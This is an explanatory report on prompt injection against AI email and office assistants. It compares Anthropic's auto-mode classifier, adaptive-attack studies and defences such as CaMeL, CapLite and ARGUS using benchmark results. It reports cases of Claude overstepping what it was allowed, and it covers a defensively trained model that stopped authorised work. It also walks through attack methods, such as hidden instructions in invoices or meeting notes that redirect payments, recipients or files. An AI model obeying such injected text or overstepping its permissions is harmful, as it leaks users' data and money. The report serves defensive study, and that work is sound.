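| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| 52 real cases in which Claude overstepped | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

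The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not the content Claude has read or Claude's explanations. Text on a hostile web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and a hijacked Claude can't influence it with explanations. If a file contains an instruction to post the user's passwords to a website, the classifier receives a user request that never mentioned passwords and an attempt to post them. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to do the work. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it has to ask the user.

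Auto mode's rules are either soft or hard denials. A user can override a soft denial by asking for that exact action, but a general request such as "clean up the repo" isn't enough. A hard denial applies whatever the user says, and the built-in one covers sending data to places that the user's settings don't list as trusted. To send data there anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or do it by hand.

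A hard denial is not deterministic, because its rules are written in ordinary prose and the classifier can fail to detect that an action breaks one. For actions that must never happen, Anthropic recommends separate deny rules, which Claude Code applies before the classifier evaluates the action.

The classifier's job is also easier in programming than it would be with email. By default it trusts only the project the programmer is working on, and most of the work stays there. Email-Bot would send information to outsiders all day, including prices to customers and addresses to couriers. The classifier would have to judge whether a given price should go to a given customer, often without having seen the customer's message. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, but the test results in its August article cover only Claude Code.

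### What zero in 720 can show

For that article, Anthropic commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, an outside company. In July 2026 the company ran 72 scenarios ten times each on the latest public versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as data theft, fraud or the loss of a password. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios beforehand.

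| Model and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Full Access mode | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attempt even without auto mode. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, that is two successes in 2,160 attempts. The test therefore gives a lot of evidence about the models' training but very little about the classifier, which had almost nothing left to stop. The comparison with OpenAI is also less conclusive because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, so the test didn't cover either company's browser safeguards.

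The true success rate could be above zero even though none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of 720 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^720. A common upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance is 5%, which here is about 0.4%.

But the 720 attempts were ten repeats of 72 scenarios, and repeats of one attack on one model tend to end the same way. If they always did, each model would have only 72 separate results, and solving (1 − *p*)^72 = 0.05 would give an upper bound of *p* ≈ 4%. Claude's output varies between runs, so a fair bound lies somewhere between this and the 0.4% for 720 independent attempts. Testing three models adds little, because all three faced the same scenarios. For a company that receives 1,000 attacks of this kind, the result is compatible with no successes, about four, or even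 about forty.

Both figures assume that the 72 scenarios are a random sample of the attacks that matter, which they aren't. Trajectory Labs had tuned them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and an attacker in July could have tuned attacks against Opus 5. The scenarios may also leave out whole kinds of attack. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents an automated method for testing agents, warns that an evaluation can overstate a model's robustness if it omits a technique, however thoroughly it tests the others. Repeating the scenarios more times wouldn't put a bound on the success rate of an attack that isn't among them.

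### Harder tests of the same models

Anthropic's results show how much the choice of attacks matters. Claude in Chrome is closer to Email-Bot than Claude Code is, because it can read a webmail inbox through the user's logins. Anthropic first tested its resistance to injection with a 2025 evaluation, which it retired after Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 all had attack success rates of zero without any probes or classifiers.

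Anthropic then tried stronger attacks from professional testers. Without extra safeguards, 3.8% of the attacks that reached Opus 5 succeeded, compared with none in the previous test. Some attacks never reach the model because it doesn't open the page that contains them.

With probes and the action classifier switched on, the new attacks failed every time against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5. Against Fable 5, 0.3% succeeded, all in scenarios Anthropic rates as low severity. Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks it ran, so outsiders can't calculate an upper bound on the success rate.

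Much of the progress seems to come from better models. Without safeguards, the new attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and 3.8% against Opus 5. The probes of that time reduced the rate for Opus 4.5 only to 16.7%. Anthropic has since improved its probes but reports their results only in combination with the action classifier, so their separate contribution is unclear.

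Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested auto mode's classifier during a two-week pilot by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had worked. Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the setting, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then ran a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of those the previous version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the previous version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

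A hostile email has to mislead Claude before the classifier has an action to check, so that 7% isn't the share of attacks that would harm a user. If 3.8% of attacks got past the model and the classifier missed 7% of those, about 0.27% would succeed, assuming the two failures are unrelated. But an attack that persuades the model because it resembles part of the job will probably lead to an action that also resembles part of the job, which the classifier is more likely to allow.

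### Attackers who adapt

Attackers can design new attacks to get past a particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, tested 12 published defences against attacks designed this way. Some of the defences guarded against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported near-zero success rates for attackers, usually by trying a fixed list of known attacks.

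The team used several methods, most of which worked by trial and error. In one, a program generated hostile texts, scored each one against the defence and had a language model rewrite the most promising. The new attacks got past most of the 12 defences more than 90% of the time. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, let through 96% of them, compared with 2% of the standard attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, chat, banking and travel tasks in which some of the content contains injections.

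Separate detectors did little better. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them, including Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth. One text that got through claimed that a new company policy required staff to log every rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain file. Offices have odd policies like this, so a detector strict enough to catch it would also stop a lot of ordinary mail.

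People were better attackers than automated search. More than 500 people took part in a competition. On a selection of scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

These attackers had advantages that a criminal might lack. They could try repeatedly, and against the detectors they could see how suspicious each text had looked. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually learns nothing from a failure, but anyone can open an account with the same product and practise there. The models in the study were older than the Claude and GPT models of 2026, so the 90% figure doesn't carry over to them. The warning about fixed lists still applies, because the scenarios in Trajectory Labs' test were also fixed before the tested models saw them. Nasr and colleagues write that the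 most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

They also thought training could give a model real robustness only if it kept generating new attacks as the model learned, and then only against the kinds of attack it generated. OpenAI takes roughly this approach with GPT-Red. Newer models are much harder to attack. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026 even attacks written by people in a public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

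The same paper, from November, shows that frontier models still fall for injections found by groups of AI agents that share notes. The more capable the attacking models were, the better they worked as a group. An attacking model has nothing to learn from if it fails every time against a strong target, so *Climbing the Hill* (September 2026) trained one on a series of weaker targets first. It then succeeded against frontier models, including some it had never practised on. Both papers came out after Anthropic's August article. Better attackers may keep pace with better defences, although both kinds of work can also supply new attacks for training models to resist them.

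Willison doubted auto mode from the start. He gave the example of a software package whose ordinary-looking setup instructions tell the agent to run another program, which then steals data. He couldn't see how any version of auto mode would prevent this, because installing what a package needs is a normal part of programming. In late August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported defeating auto mode in three or four out of five runs, a small sample. Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Rehberger's attack was not among Trajectory Labs' 72 scenarios. Willison (2026) later accepted a reader's point that the attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, because Claude hadn't followed any hostile instructions. The distinction matters little to the person whose data is at risk, and the case shows how a system can pass an injection test and still be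 open to attack.

### What resistance costs

A model can also resist injections by doing less. In an early example from AgentDojo in 2024, cited in *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026), adding a detector cut the share of tasks that OpenAI's GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%, even when there was no attack. The detector kept mistaking harmless content for attacks. On those figures, a user would have lost about four in ten of the tasks that the assistant could otherwise do.

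Newer defences can have much smaller drawbacks, though the evidence comes from different kinds of work. Bhowmik tested four defences that protect an assistant's long-term memory, using questions about long conversations. None measurably reduced the accuracy of the answers, and using all four together increased token use by 4.5%. But one withheld at least one stored memory in 14.9% of questions, and in a check of 50 withheld memories, only two had been withheld for a good reason. The test involved no sending or scheduling, where a missing detail might do more harm.

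Training has drawbacks too. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences on Gemma-4-12B, a small open model from Google, using the benchmarks AgentDojo and AgentDyn. AgentDyn consists of shopping, programming and everyday tasks in which outside content may include instructions that the agent should follow. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack and the share of attacks that succeeded.

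| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: successful attacks | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| PromptGuard 2, a detector | 84.5% | 16.1% | 60.0% | 37.9% |
| SecAlign++, defensive training | 77.3% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 1.0% |
| RAISED, their own training method | 83.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

SecAlign++ stopped nearly all the attacks, but on AgentDyn the model completed about a quarter fewer tasks. Dhouib and colleagues found that models with such training sometimes stopped partway through authorised work. In one case, the user wanted to change a password. The original model used its tools to fetch the verification code and finished the task. The trained model asked the user for the code, although it had been instructed to complete the task by itself. Its training had taught it to distrust any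 instructions in tool results, including those it needed for the task.

RAISED avoids most of this loss. It first records how the original model handles a task with clean content, then trains a copy to behave the same way when the content contains an injection. The training material includes many tasks that depend on legitimate instructions from tools, so the model also practices following those.

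The size of the loss also depends on the model. On Nemotron, another open model, SecAlign++ reduced the share of tasks completed on AgentDyn only from 25.0% to 22.2%, and slightly raised it on AgentDojo. All the attacks in the comparison were fixed in advance. SecAlign++ is the training method behind MetaSecAlign, the model that Nasr and colleagues got past 96% of the time, so its 1% is little evidence of how it would do against an attacker who adapts. RAISED hasn't yet been tested against adaptive attacks.

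The detector reduced task completion only slightly when there was no attack, but much more during one. Gemma completed 42.9% of the AgentDojo tasks that contained an injection with PromptGuard 2, compared with 64.0% without it. A hostile email can therefore stop an assistant from doing its work even when the theft fails. If a detector removes a whole message because of one suspicious sentence, the customer's question is lost too.

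### When the email is supposed to give the instructions

Action checks work best when the user's request says what should happen. But people often ask an assistant to do whatever an email requires. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls this a context-dependent task, because the assistant can't know the right action until it reads the content. If the user says "do what Alice asked in her email", a model that refuses all instructions in emails can't complete the task.

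In one example, a user asks an assistant to pay the latest electricity bill, and an attacker has added a note to the bill saying that the same amount must also go to a second account as a service charge. A check that only tests whether the user's request calls for a payment will allow both transfers, because they use the same tool and the request didn't mention any account or amount.

Weng and colleagues built a benchmark of 320 attacks, each written to fit its task, and a defence called ARGUS. ARGUS records which pieces of text led to each proposed action and marks those that look out of place. Before an action that changes anything, it checks whether the unmarked text alone would justify the action and whether the action fits the user's original request. ARGUS reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 28.8% to 3.8%. With it, the agent completed 87.5% of the tasks when no attack was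 present and used about 24% more tokens. These figures come from the researchers' own benchmark, and models do the marking and judging. If the only false detail in a fake invoice is the bank account, there may be no odd passage for ARGUS to mark.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that, before each action, runs the same step again with the outside content rewritten to keep its information but remove any commands. If the action disappears in the second run, the system treats the outside text as the cause and blocks the action. No fixed attack succeeded. When the researchers adapted the attacks to the defence, using a method based on Nasr and colleagues' work, 6.6% succeeded with Gemini 2.5 as the agent's model, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against the leading rival defences. With the defence, the agent completed about 3% fewer tasks and used about twice as many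 tokens.

He et al. exclude one situation from AttriGuard's scope. If the user tells the agent to complete the to-do list in a file that a stranger can edit, the stranger can add an item without needing an injection, because the user has already let the stranger choose the tasks. The instruction "Answer whatever comes in" gives strangers less control, and AttriGuard should still stop an email that orders Email-Bot to write to a third address. But the customer's question is supposed to determine what the reply says, so AttriGuard may treat a question about another client's discount as part of the work that the sales manager asked for.

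## Can software around the model limit what injected text can do?

A developer can also assume that the model will sometimes follow instructions in hostile text, and build the rest of the assistant to limit the harm. The assistant can still read strangers' mail, search the private mailbox and send messages, but ordinary code stops the text it has read from determining where those messages go. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) requires that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input cannot trigger any harmful action. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents can give reliable security guarantees while agents and their defences both depend on current language models, so their designs limit what an agent can be asked to do.

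Splitting work between sessions takes away one capability at a time. These designs keep all three available for a single request.

### Fixing the plan first

Suppose the sales manager asks Email-Bot to send tomorrow's appointments to her deputy, at an address she types in. A planning model receives only this request and a list of tools, and it writes two steps: fetch tomorrow's appointments, then email them to that address. Ordinary code carries out the steps. If an outsider's invitation contains an instruction to forward the latest contracts as well, the contracts aren't sent, because the plan has no such step and the assistant can't add one after reading the invitation.

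The plan fixes which tools the assistant uses and in what order, but not always the values passed to them. If the manager had asked Email-Bot to send the appointments to whoever is covering for her, the assistant would have to find that person's address in the calendar, and hostile text there could supply a different one. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) notes that in the simple version of this design, an injection can still choose the details of planned calls.

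### A reader that cannot act

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes another design, which uses two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use the tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes work between them.

If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it. The controller stores the message and returns only a name for it, such as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the real text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2 and displays it to the user when the privileged model requests that. The privileged model never receives the text of the email or the summary, so an instruction in the email to delete the mailbox reaches only the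 quarantined model, which can't delete anything.

As with a restricted handover between sessions, the quarantined model may return an answer that code can check completely, such as one label from a fixed list. This suits inbox sorting. If the model reads each message separately and can answer only "customer", "invoice", "newsletter" or "other", a hostile email can end up in the wrong folder, but it can't make the assistant archive the bank's fraud warning.

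Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single new feature that passes untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection. An attacker can also trick the user into leaking private data. In Willison's example, the hijacked model encodes private text as a string of characters and tells the user to paste it into a website to see a funny picture of a monkey.

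### Sending Bob his document

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in Willison's design and built a system called CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, reproduces their example of the gap. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name. The privileged model can plan the steps without seeing the notes. But the quarantined model has to find the address in the notes, and an instruction hidden there can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the original plan but sends the document to the attacker.

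In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, a common programming language. A simplified program for Bob's document would look like this, with `reader` standing for the quarantined model:

```
notes = find_latest_meeting_notes()
name = reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address = reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
file = fetch_file(name)
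send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

Special software runs the program line by line and attaches a record to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes this record as listing the sources the value came from and the people who may read it. The record therefore shows that the address came from the notes, even though it looks like any other address.

| Value | Where it comes from | Can hostile text in the notes change it? |
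|---|---|---|
| The steps and their order | The user's request | No |
| The name of the document | The notes | Yes |
| Bob's address | The notes | Yes |
| The contents of the file | The company's storage | Only by naming a different file |

The important check comes at the last line, before the email is sent. Each tool has a rule, written in code, that allows or refuses each call after examining its details and their records. Looking up the notes is always allowed, but sending an email requires a trusted recipient. If the user's rules already accept the address in the notes, the email goes out without a prompt. If the address is unknown, as the attacker's would be, the software can ask the user.

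The attacker could instead keep Bob's address and change which document is sent, so that Bob receives the payroll file. A rule about recipients would allow this because Bob is trusted. Checking the payroll file's record of permitted readers can prevent it, provided that the record doesn't include Bob. But if the attacker chooses an old price list that Bob may also read, both checks would allow it to be sent.

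A legitimate request can fail the check too. If Bob is a new customer, his real address is unknown, just like the attacker's, so the user has to approve the message. If Bob had asked for the document by email, code could have taken his address from the verified sender line without relying on a model to find it.

Somebody also has to write and update the rules. The DeepMind researchers list this as a limitation, along with the fatigue of users who have to approve exceptions, and say CaMeL doesn't fully solve prompt injection. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and still finds Amazon's access permissions system hard to understand, so he is nervous about asking ordinary users to think about such policies. Still, he called CaMeL the first credible mitigation he had seen, because it relies on established security engineering rather than on another model that might catch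 only 99% of attacks.

The design also has a privacy benefit. The planning model has to be capable, but it needs only the user's request. A smaller model on the user's own computer could read the mail, so the company that runs the planning model would never receive it.

Since the planning model writes the program before it sees any data, it has to know in advance what form each tool's results will take. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed a reasonable share of tasks in two benchmarks only after the researchers added this information to the tool descriptions, which they consider modest work that a developer does once. Calendar entries and order records are easy to describe because they have fixed fields, but the body of a customer's email has none, so the quarantined model has to turn it into values the program can use.

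*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) claims to have found holes in CaMeL's protection and presents a rival system, which includes software that the researchers have mathematically proved correct. They tested their agent only on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They also had to weaken the protection for some kinds of task, though their system makes developers state explicitly where they do so.

### Rules for each call

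Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT leave the model more freedom while it works. With each of them, a model writes down what the assistant should be allowed to do, and the system compares the assistant's calls with that. Each system asks the model for something different:

| System | What the model writes | How the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | A policy saying which calls the assistant may make, updated after each call | Checks every call against the current policy |
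| IPIGuard | A map of the planned calls and of which ones depend on others, written before reading | Keeps to the planned changes but lets the assistant use any reading tool |
| DRIFT | The expected sequence of calls and a checklist for their details, written before reading | Checks departures from the plan and hides conflicting instructions |
| CaMeL | A program, written before reading | Runs the program and checks the origin of the values in each call |

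IPIGuard lets the assistant read freely, which helps when it can't know in advance which file it will need. But opening a web address counts as reading, and the attack on Notion's agents showed that a reading tool can send data out. Xu and colleagues tested this with web pages that told the assistant to fetch an attacker's address with the page's text written into it. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 85 of 168 runs. It succeeded in 69 with IPIGuard, 21 with Progent and none with CaMeL.

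Progent's weak point is that a model updates the policy after each call, and may do so after reading hostile content. A developer or user could write the policy instead, but would have to foresee what each request needs.

### How much the request leaves open

How much protection these systems can give, and how much work they prevent, depends on what the user has already settled. The sales manager could make three requests that look similar:

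| Request | What she has settled | What outside text has to supply | What code can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Send the October price list to Ana at this address" | The action, the file and the recipient | Nothing | That the action, file and recipient match her request |
| "Send Bob the document he asked for" | The action and the person | The address and the file | That this address may receive this file |
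| "Do what Alice asked in her email" | Whom to listen to | The action itself | That general rules permit the action |

Making the plan in advance has no drawback with Ana's price list, because the assistant can choose its action without reading anything. The plan still works with Bob's document, but the software has to check two values that somebody else may have changed, and sometimes the user has to confirm them.

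The manager's request to do what Alice's email asks is a context-dependent task. A planning model that can't see the email can't write a useful program, because it doesn't know whether she wants a file, a meeting or a payment. If the developer lets it read the email first, anything in the email can influence the plan, including a paragraph that Alice pasted from an outsider. The software can still refuse a payment to an unknown account, but it can't check Alice's requests against the manager's instructions, because the manager only said to follow Alice.

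The planner could prepare for several possibilities, for example by writing a program that sends a file if Alice wants one and proposes a time if she wants a meeting. An attacker could then influence which option the assistant takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this "branch steering" and considers it inherent in systems whose next step depends on data. The researchers adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, whose plans need many such branches because they must react to whatever the screen shows. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, the larger commercial models kept at most 57% of their performance under this design, although some small open models improved by up to 19%.

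Restricting an assistant to prepared options at least limits the damage. Email-Bot could have a program that uses the sender's own order record to answer questions about deliveries and offers free times for meetings. An attacker could trigger the wrong option but could not add a new one. The manager would still have to handle any email that fits neither option, such as a complaint.

Such requests are a problem for most defences. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 defences published up to October 2025 and judged that 34 could not support context-dependent tasks. Most of the 34 treat the user's own words as the only standard for what the assistant may do. The survey lists CaMeL among the defences limited to tasks the user fully specifies, and Progent and DRIFT among the seven that can handle other tasks. Its category of context-dependent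 tasks is somewhat broader than requests like the one about Alice, because it includes tasks in which the assistant only takes a detail from what it has read.

Wang and colleagues found no context-dependent tasks in any of the five benchmarks they reviewed, so a defence could make the assistant ignore most of what it read with little effect on its score. They built a benchmark, AgentPI, that includes such tasks. In some, the agent must fill in a detail, follow an "if" condition or pick the lowest of several numbers, and in others it must follow the instructions in a particular document.

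On this benchmark, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks that called a different tool to nearly zero, but the agent using it completed under 30% of its tasks when there was no attack. Progent and MELON, a system that reruns the agent with the user's request hidden, gave little protection against attacks that changed a detail, a condition or a calculation. These attacks led to actions of a permitted kind, and neither system checked the reasoning behind them. Wang and colleagues tested only GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, so its failures may not carry over to current assistants.

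The loss was smaller in another test on the same model. On their benchmark of 320 attacks, Weng and colleagues found that DRIFT reduced successful attacks from 28.8% to 8.1%. When not under attack, the agent completed 80.0% of tasks with DRIFT and 92.5% without it. DRIFT almost tripled token use, and a quarter of attacks still succeeded in the category where it did worst. A simpler defence used the user's request to choose which tools to permit and blocked all others. The agent completed only 65.0% of tasks with this defence, and 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

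ARGUS, Weng and colleagues' own system, lost less than either, but it provides less certainty than ordinary code because it relies on models for its judgments.

### Fifteen smaller models

Progent, IPIGuard, DRIFT and CaMeL all depend on a policy, map, checklist or program that a model writes. Their designers tested them mainly on large commercial models. Xu and colleagues asked whether smaller models could write these reliably, which matters to organisations that would rather run an assistant on their own computers than send their mail to a vendor.

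The evaluation covered 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Thirteen had between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters, and the other two had 32 and 35 billion. Each model ran AgentDojo's 97 user tasks without an attack, then 949 combinations of a user task and an injected instruction. The attack success rate counts only the 929 combinations in which the attacker's goal required the assistant to use a tool.

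The researchers also tested their own system, CapLite, in which no model writes rules. Ordinary code uses each tool's name and description to determine whether it reads or changes something, and which of its inputs determine who or what it affects. A planning model sees only the user's request and commits the assistant to certain changes, such as sending one email. The assistant may then look things up, but it can't add, remove or reorder the changes. Before each change, code checks that the recipient, account, amount or file appears word for word in the user's request.

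For the request about Bob, CapLite would plan the email and find his address in the notes, but would have to ask the user to confirm the address because the user never typed it. CaMeL would skip this question if the address was already on the trusted list.

The table shows the averages for the 15 models. Tokens are a measure of computing cost.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks | Tokens per run |
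|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 16.66% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 4.85% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 3.12% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 1.54% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 0.14% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0% | 17,100 |

CaMeL and CapLite stopped nearly all the attacks, but with either defence the models completed fewer than half as many tasks as they did with no defence and no attack. Their scores were slightly higher under attack, probably because the attacked runs repeat some tasks more often than others.

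The models made different mistakes depending on what they had to write. The policies they wrote for Progent let through 676 attacks in 13,935 runs and blocked between 25% and 77% of the changes the assistants attempted. In CaMeL, a bad program usually fails to run, so the task goes undone but the user's data stays safe. On eight of the 15 models, more than 15% of runs ended without a working program, and on one model 68% did. DRIFT's low attack rate is partly misleading because an assistant that does very little is hard to misuse, and on the four models where no attack succeeded, the assistant completed less than 10% of its tasks.

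CapLite's zero is stronger evidence than the zero in 720 that Trajectory Labs found for Claude. Claude might have obeyed a better-written attack, but no wording in an email can put the attacker's address into a request the user has already typed. The guarantee covers only changes to recipients, amounts, files and similar details, and it assumes that the code classifies the tools correctly. Xu and colleagues compared the code's classification of AgentDojo's 74 tools with a model's labels, and the two agreed on which tools read and which change things.

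Researchers removed CapLite's parts one at a time to see which mattered. Without the final check, eight of the models completed an average of 31.2% of the tasks instead of 25.6%, and 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. When the planner could add changes after reading, 53 attacks succeeded, because an attacker could ask for an extra action that used only names and amounts already in the user's request.

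Most of CapLite's failures had little to do with the security check. In 43% of the unsuccessful runs without an attack, the planner left out a change that the task needed or chose the wrong one. In another 38%, nothing stopped the plan but the result was wrong. Requests for confirmation caused only 8% to 12% of the failures. Nobody answered them in the experiment, but a real user could have. An office inbox might produce more of these requests than AgentDojo does, since people rarely type out full addresses and file names for an assistant.

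### Larger models

The averages for these 15 models can't predict the loss with a frontier model (one of the most capable available), but results from the strongest of the 15 give some idea of what causes the loss. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, CaMeL had no working program in 22.9% of runs with the smallest model and 3.3% with the largest, which has 12 billion parameters. But the largest still completed only 53.6% of the tasks with CaMeL, compared with 81.4% without a defence. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B completed 90.7% without a defence and 42.3% with either CaMeL or CapLite. It did much better with Progent (76.3%) and DRIFT (75.3%), but some attacks succeeded against both.

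Badly written programs therefore explain only part of the loss. A better model would plan better, but it would still have to plan before reading the content. The size of the remaining loss depends on how many tasks are like the request about Alice.

The attack rates don't carry over to frontier models either. Larger Qwen3 models followed more injected instructions, probably because they were better at following instructions of any kind. Attacks on Progent succeeded 3.0% of the time with the smallest model and 14.2% with the largest. Vendors train frontier models specifically to resist injections, which would leave far fewer successful attacks for the surrounding software to prevent.

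CaMeL's designers were more optimistic about large models. They wrote that their approach "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark, in a passage Willison quotes. He and colleagues later ran CaMeL and IPIGuard on 92 AgentDojo tasks with two larger models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They averaged the results under attack over four fixed kinds of injection.

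| Model | Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 57.6% | 42.7% | 16.9% | 11 seconds |
| | IPIGuard | 73.9% | 66.6% | 3.4% | 103 seconds |
| | CaMeL | 38.0% | 42.5% | 0% | 165 seconds |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 59.8% | 47.7% | 15.5% | 14 seconds |
| | IPIGuard | 57.6% | 52.6% | 2.2% | 52 seconds |
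| | CaMeL | 37.0% | 39.3% | 0% | 105 seconds |

CaMeL stopped every attack on both models, but it lowered the assistant's task completion rate by about 20 percentage points when there was no attack. Under attack, the completion rate on Gemini was the same with CaMeL as with no defence, because injections disrupted the undefended assistant's work and hardly affected CaMeL's. A company that expects a lot of hostile mail would therefore lose less by using CaMeL than the no-attack results suggest.

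IPIGuard helped Gemini complete more tasks. He and colleagues found that Gemini often stopped to ask the user what time it was, and that IPIGuard's fixed order of calls reduced these interruptions. A plan can evidently improve an assistant's work as well as restrict it, though the benefit would be smaller for a model without this habit.

The delay might matter as much to users as the lost tasks. A sales manager who waits nearly three minutes for a reply that used to take 11 seconds may write it herself, but the delay would hardly matter for work done overnight.

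He and colleagues designed a competing defence, so they had an interest in showing CaMeL's weaknesses. They tested it on two models well behind those of late 2026, and Xu and colleagues didn't test a frontier model. The two studies give good evidence that CaMeL prevents the actions it is designed to prevent, but much less evidence about how many tasks it would stop an assistant built on a current frontier model from completing.

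### What injected text can still change

The systems that best control an assistant's actions still allow some harms. CapLite lets outside text determine dates and times, because users who ask to move a meeting often expect the assistant to find the new time in an email. A hostile invitation could therefore make the assistant schedule the correct meeting and attendees for the wrong time.

Injected text can also make the assistant's answer to the user false. One AgentDojo attack hides an instruction in a hotel review to include a certain sentence in the final answer. In one run that Xu and colleagues describe, the undefended assistant repeated the sentence, and so did the assistants protected by Progent, IPIGuard and CapLite. The attack needs no tool, so it doesn't appear in the attack rates. It failed against CaMeL in that run because CaMeL's planning model never read the review. But a user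 who asks for a summary of an email has to get it from a model that has read the email, and Barracuda's invoice scam relied on such a summary.

Hostile text can also send the assistant to the wrong record. Xu and colleagues planted a copy of the item the user wanted, such as a file or an invitation, under the same description, and added an instruction pointing to the copy. The assistant changed, deleted or sent the copy in 49 of 104 runs without a defence, 43 with IPIGuard and 32 with Progent. This happened twice with CaMeL and never with CapLite, which accepts an item's identifier only if the user has typed it. When the researchers let CapLite accept any item whose description matched the request, the attack succeeded in 23 of 103 runs, because a matching description does not show who created the item.

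An attacker may only want to stop the assistant from working. Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 defences and found none that protected against this, although researchers have published attacks that trap an agent in an endless loop.

The most serious gap for Email-Bot is the text of its messages. If the sales manager tells it to answer a customer and gives the customer's address, CapLite checks that the reply goes to that address, but a model writes the reply from whatever it has read. A dishonest customer could therefore still get a reply that reveals another client's discount.

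CaMeL can do more here, because its record of who may read the discount carries over to the draft, which lets it stop the email. But, like a rule that limits the assistant to the customer's own records, it would also stop an honest reply that used internal mail to explain a late delivery. The manager could mark that information as suitable for customers beforehand, or approve the reply.

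## What do vendors switch on by default, and who carries the risk?

The assistants on sale in late 2026 rely mainly on account permissions, approval prompts and automated checks. The vendor decides which of these are on by default, and the customer can change some of them. The table shows the default settings for ordinary office work.

| Assistant | What it can read | What it does without asking | When it asks | What an administrator can switch off |
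|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with connected apps | Mail, calendars and files in accounts the user connects | Reads, and takes actions OpenAI rates as low-risk | May ask before sending mail, deleting files or buying something, or may refuse | Each app, and in many apps single actions |
| Claude on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans | Connected accounts, chosen folders, web pages | Most actions, unless an automated check flags them | Before permanently deleting files, and before using tools the user has set to "Always ask" | Cowork, the browser, the automatic mode |
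| Claude on Enterprise plans | The same | Uses tools the user has set to "Always allow", if the organisation permits it | Before other actions in connected accounts | The same |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | Mail and files the employee can open, and the web | Searches | The employee presses "send" | Web search |
| Copilot Cowork | Mail and files the employee can open | Reads, researches, writes documents | Before sending mail, posting in Teams, scheduling or changing files | Cowork as a whole, and its browser |
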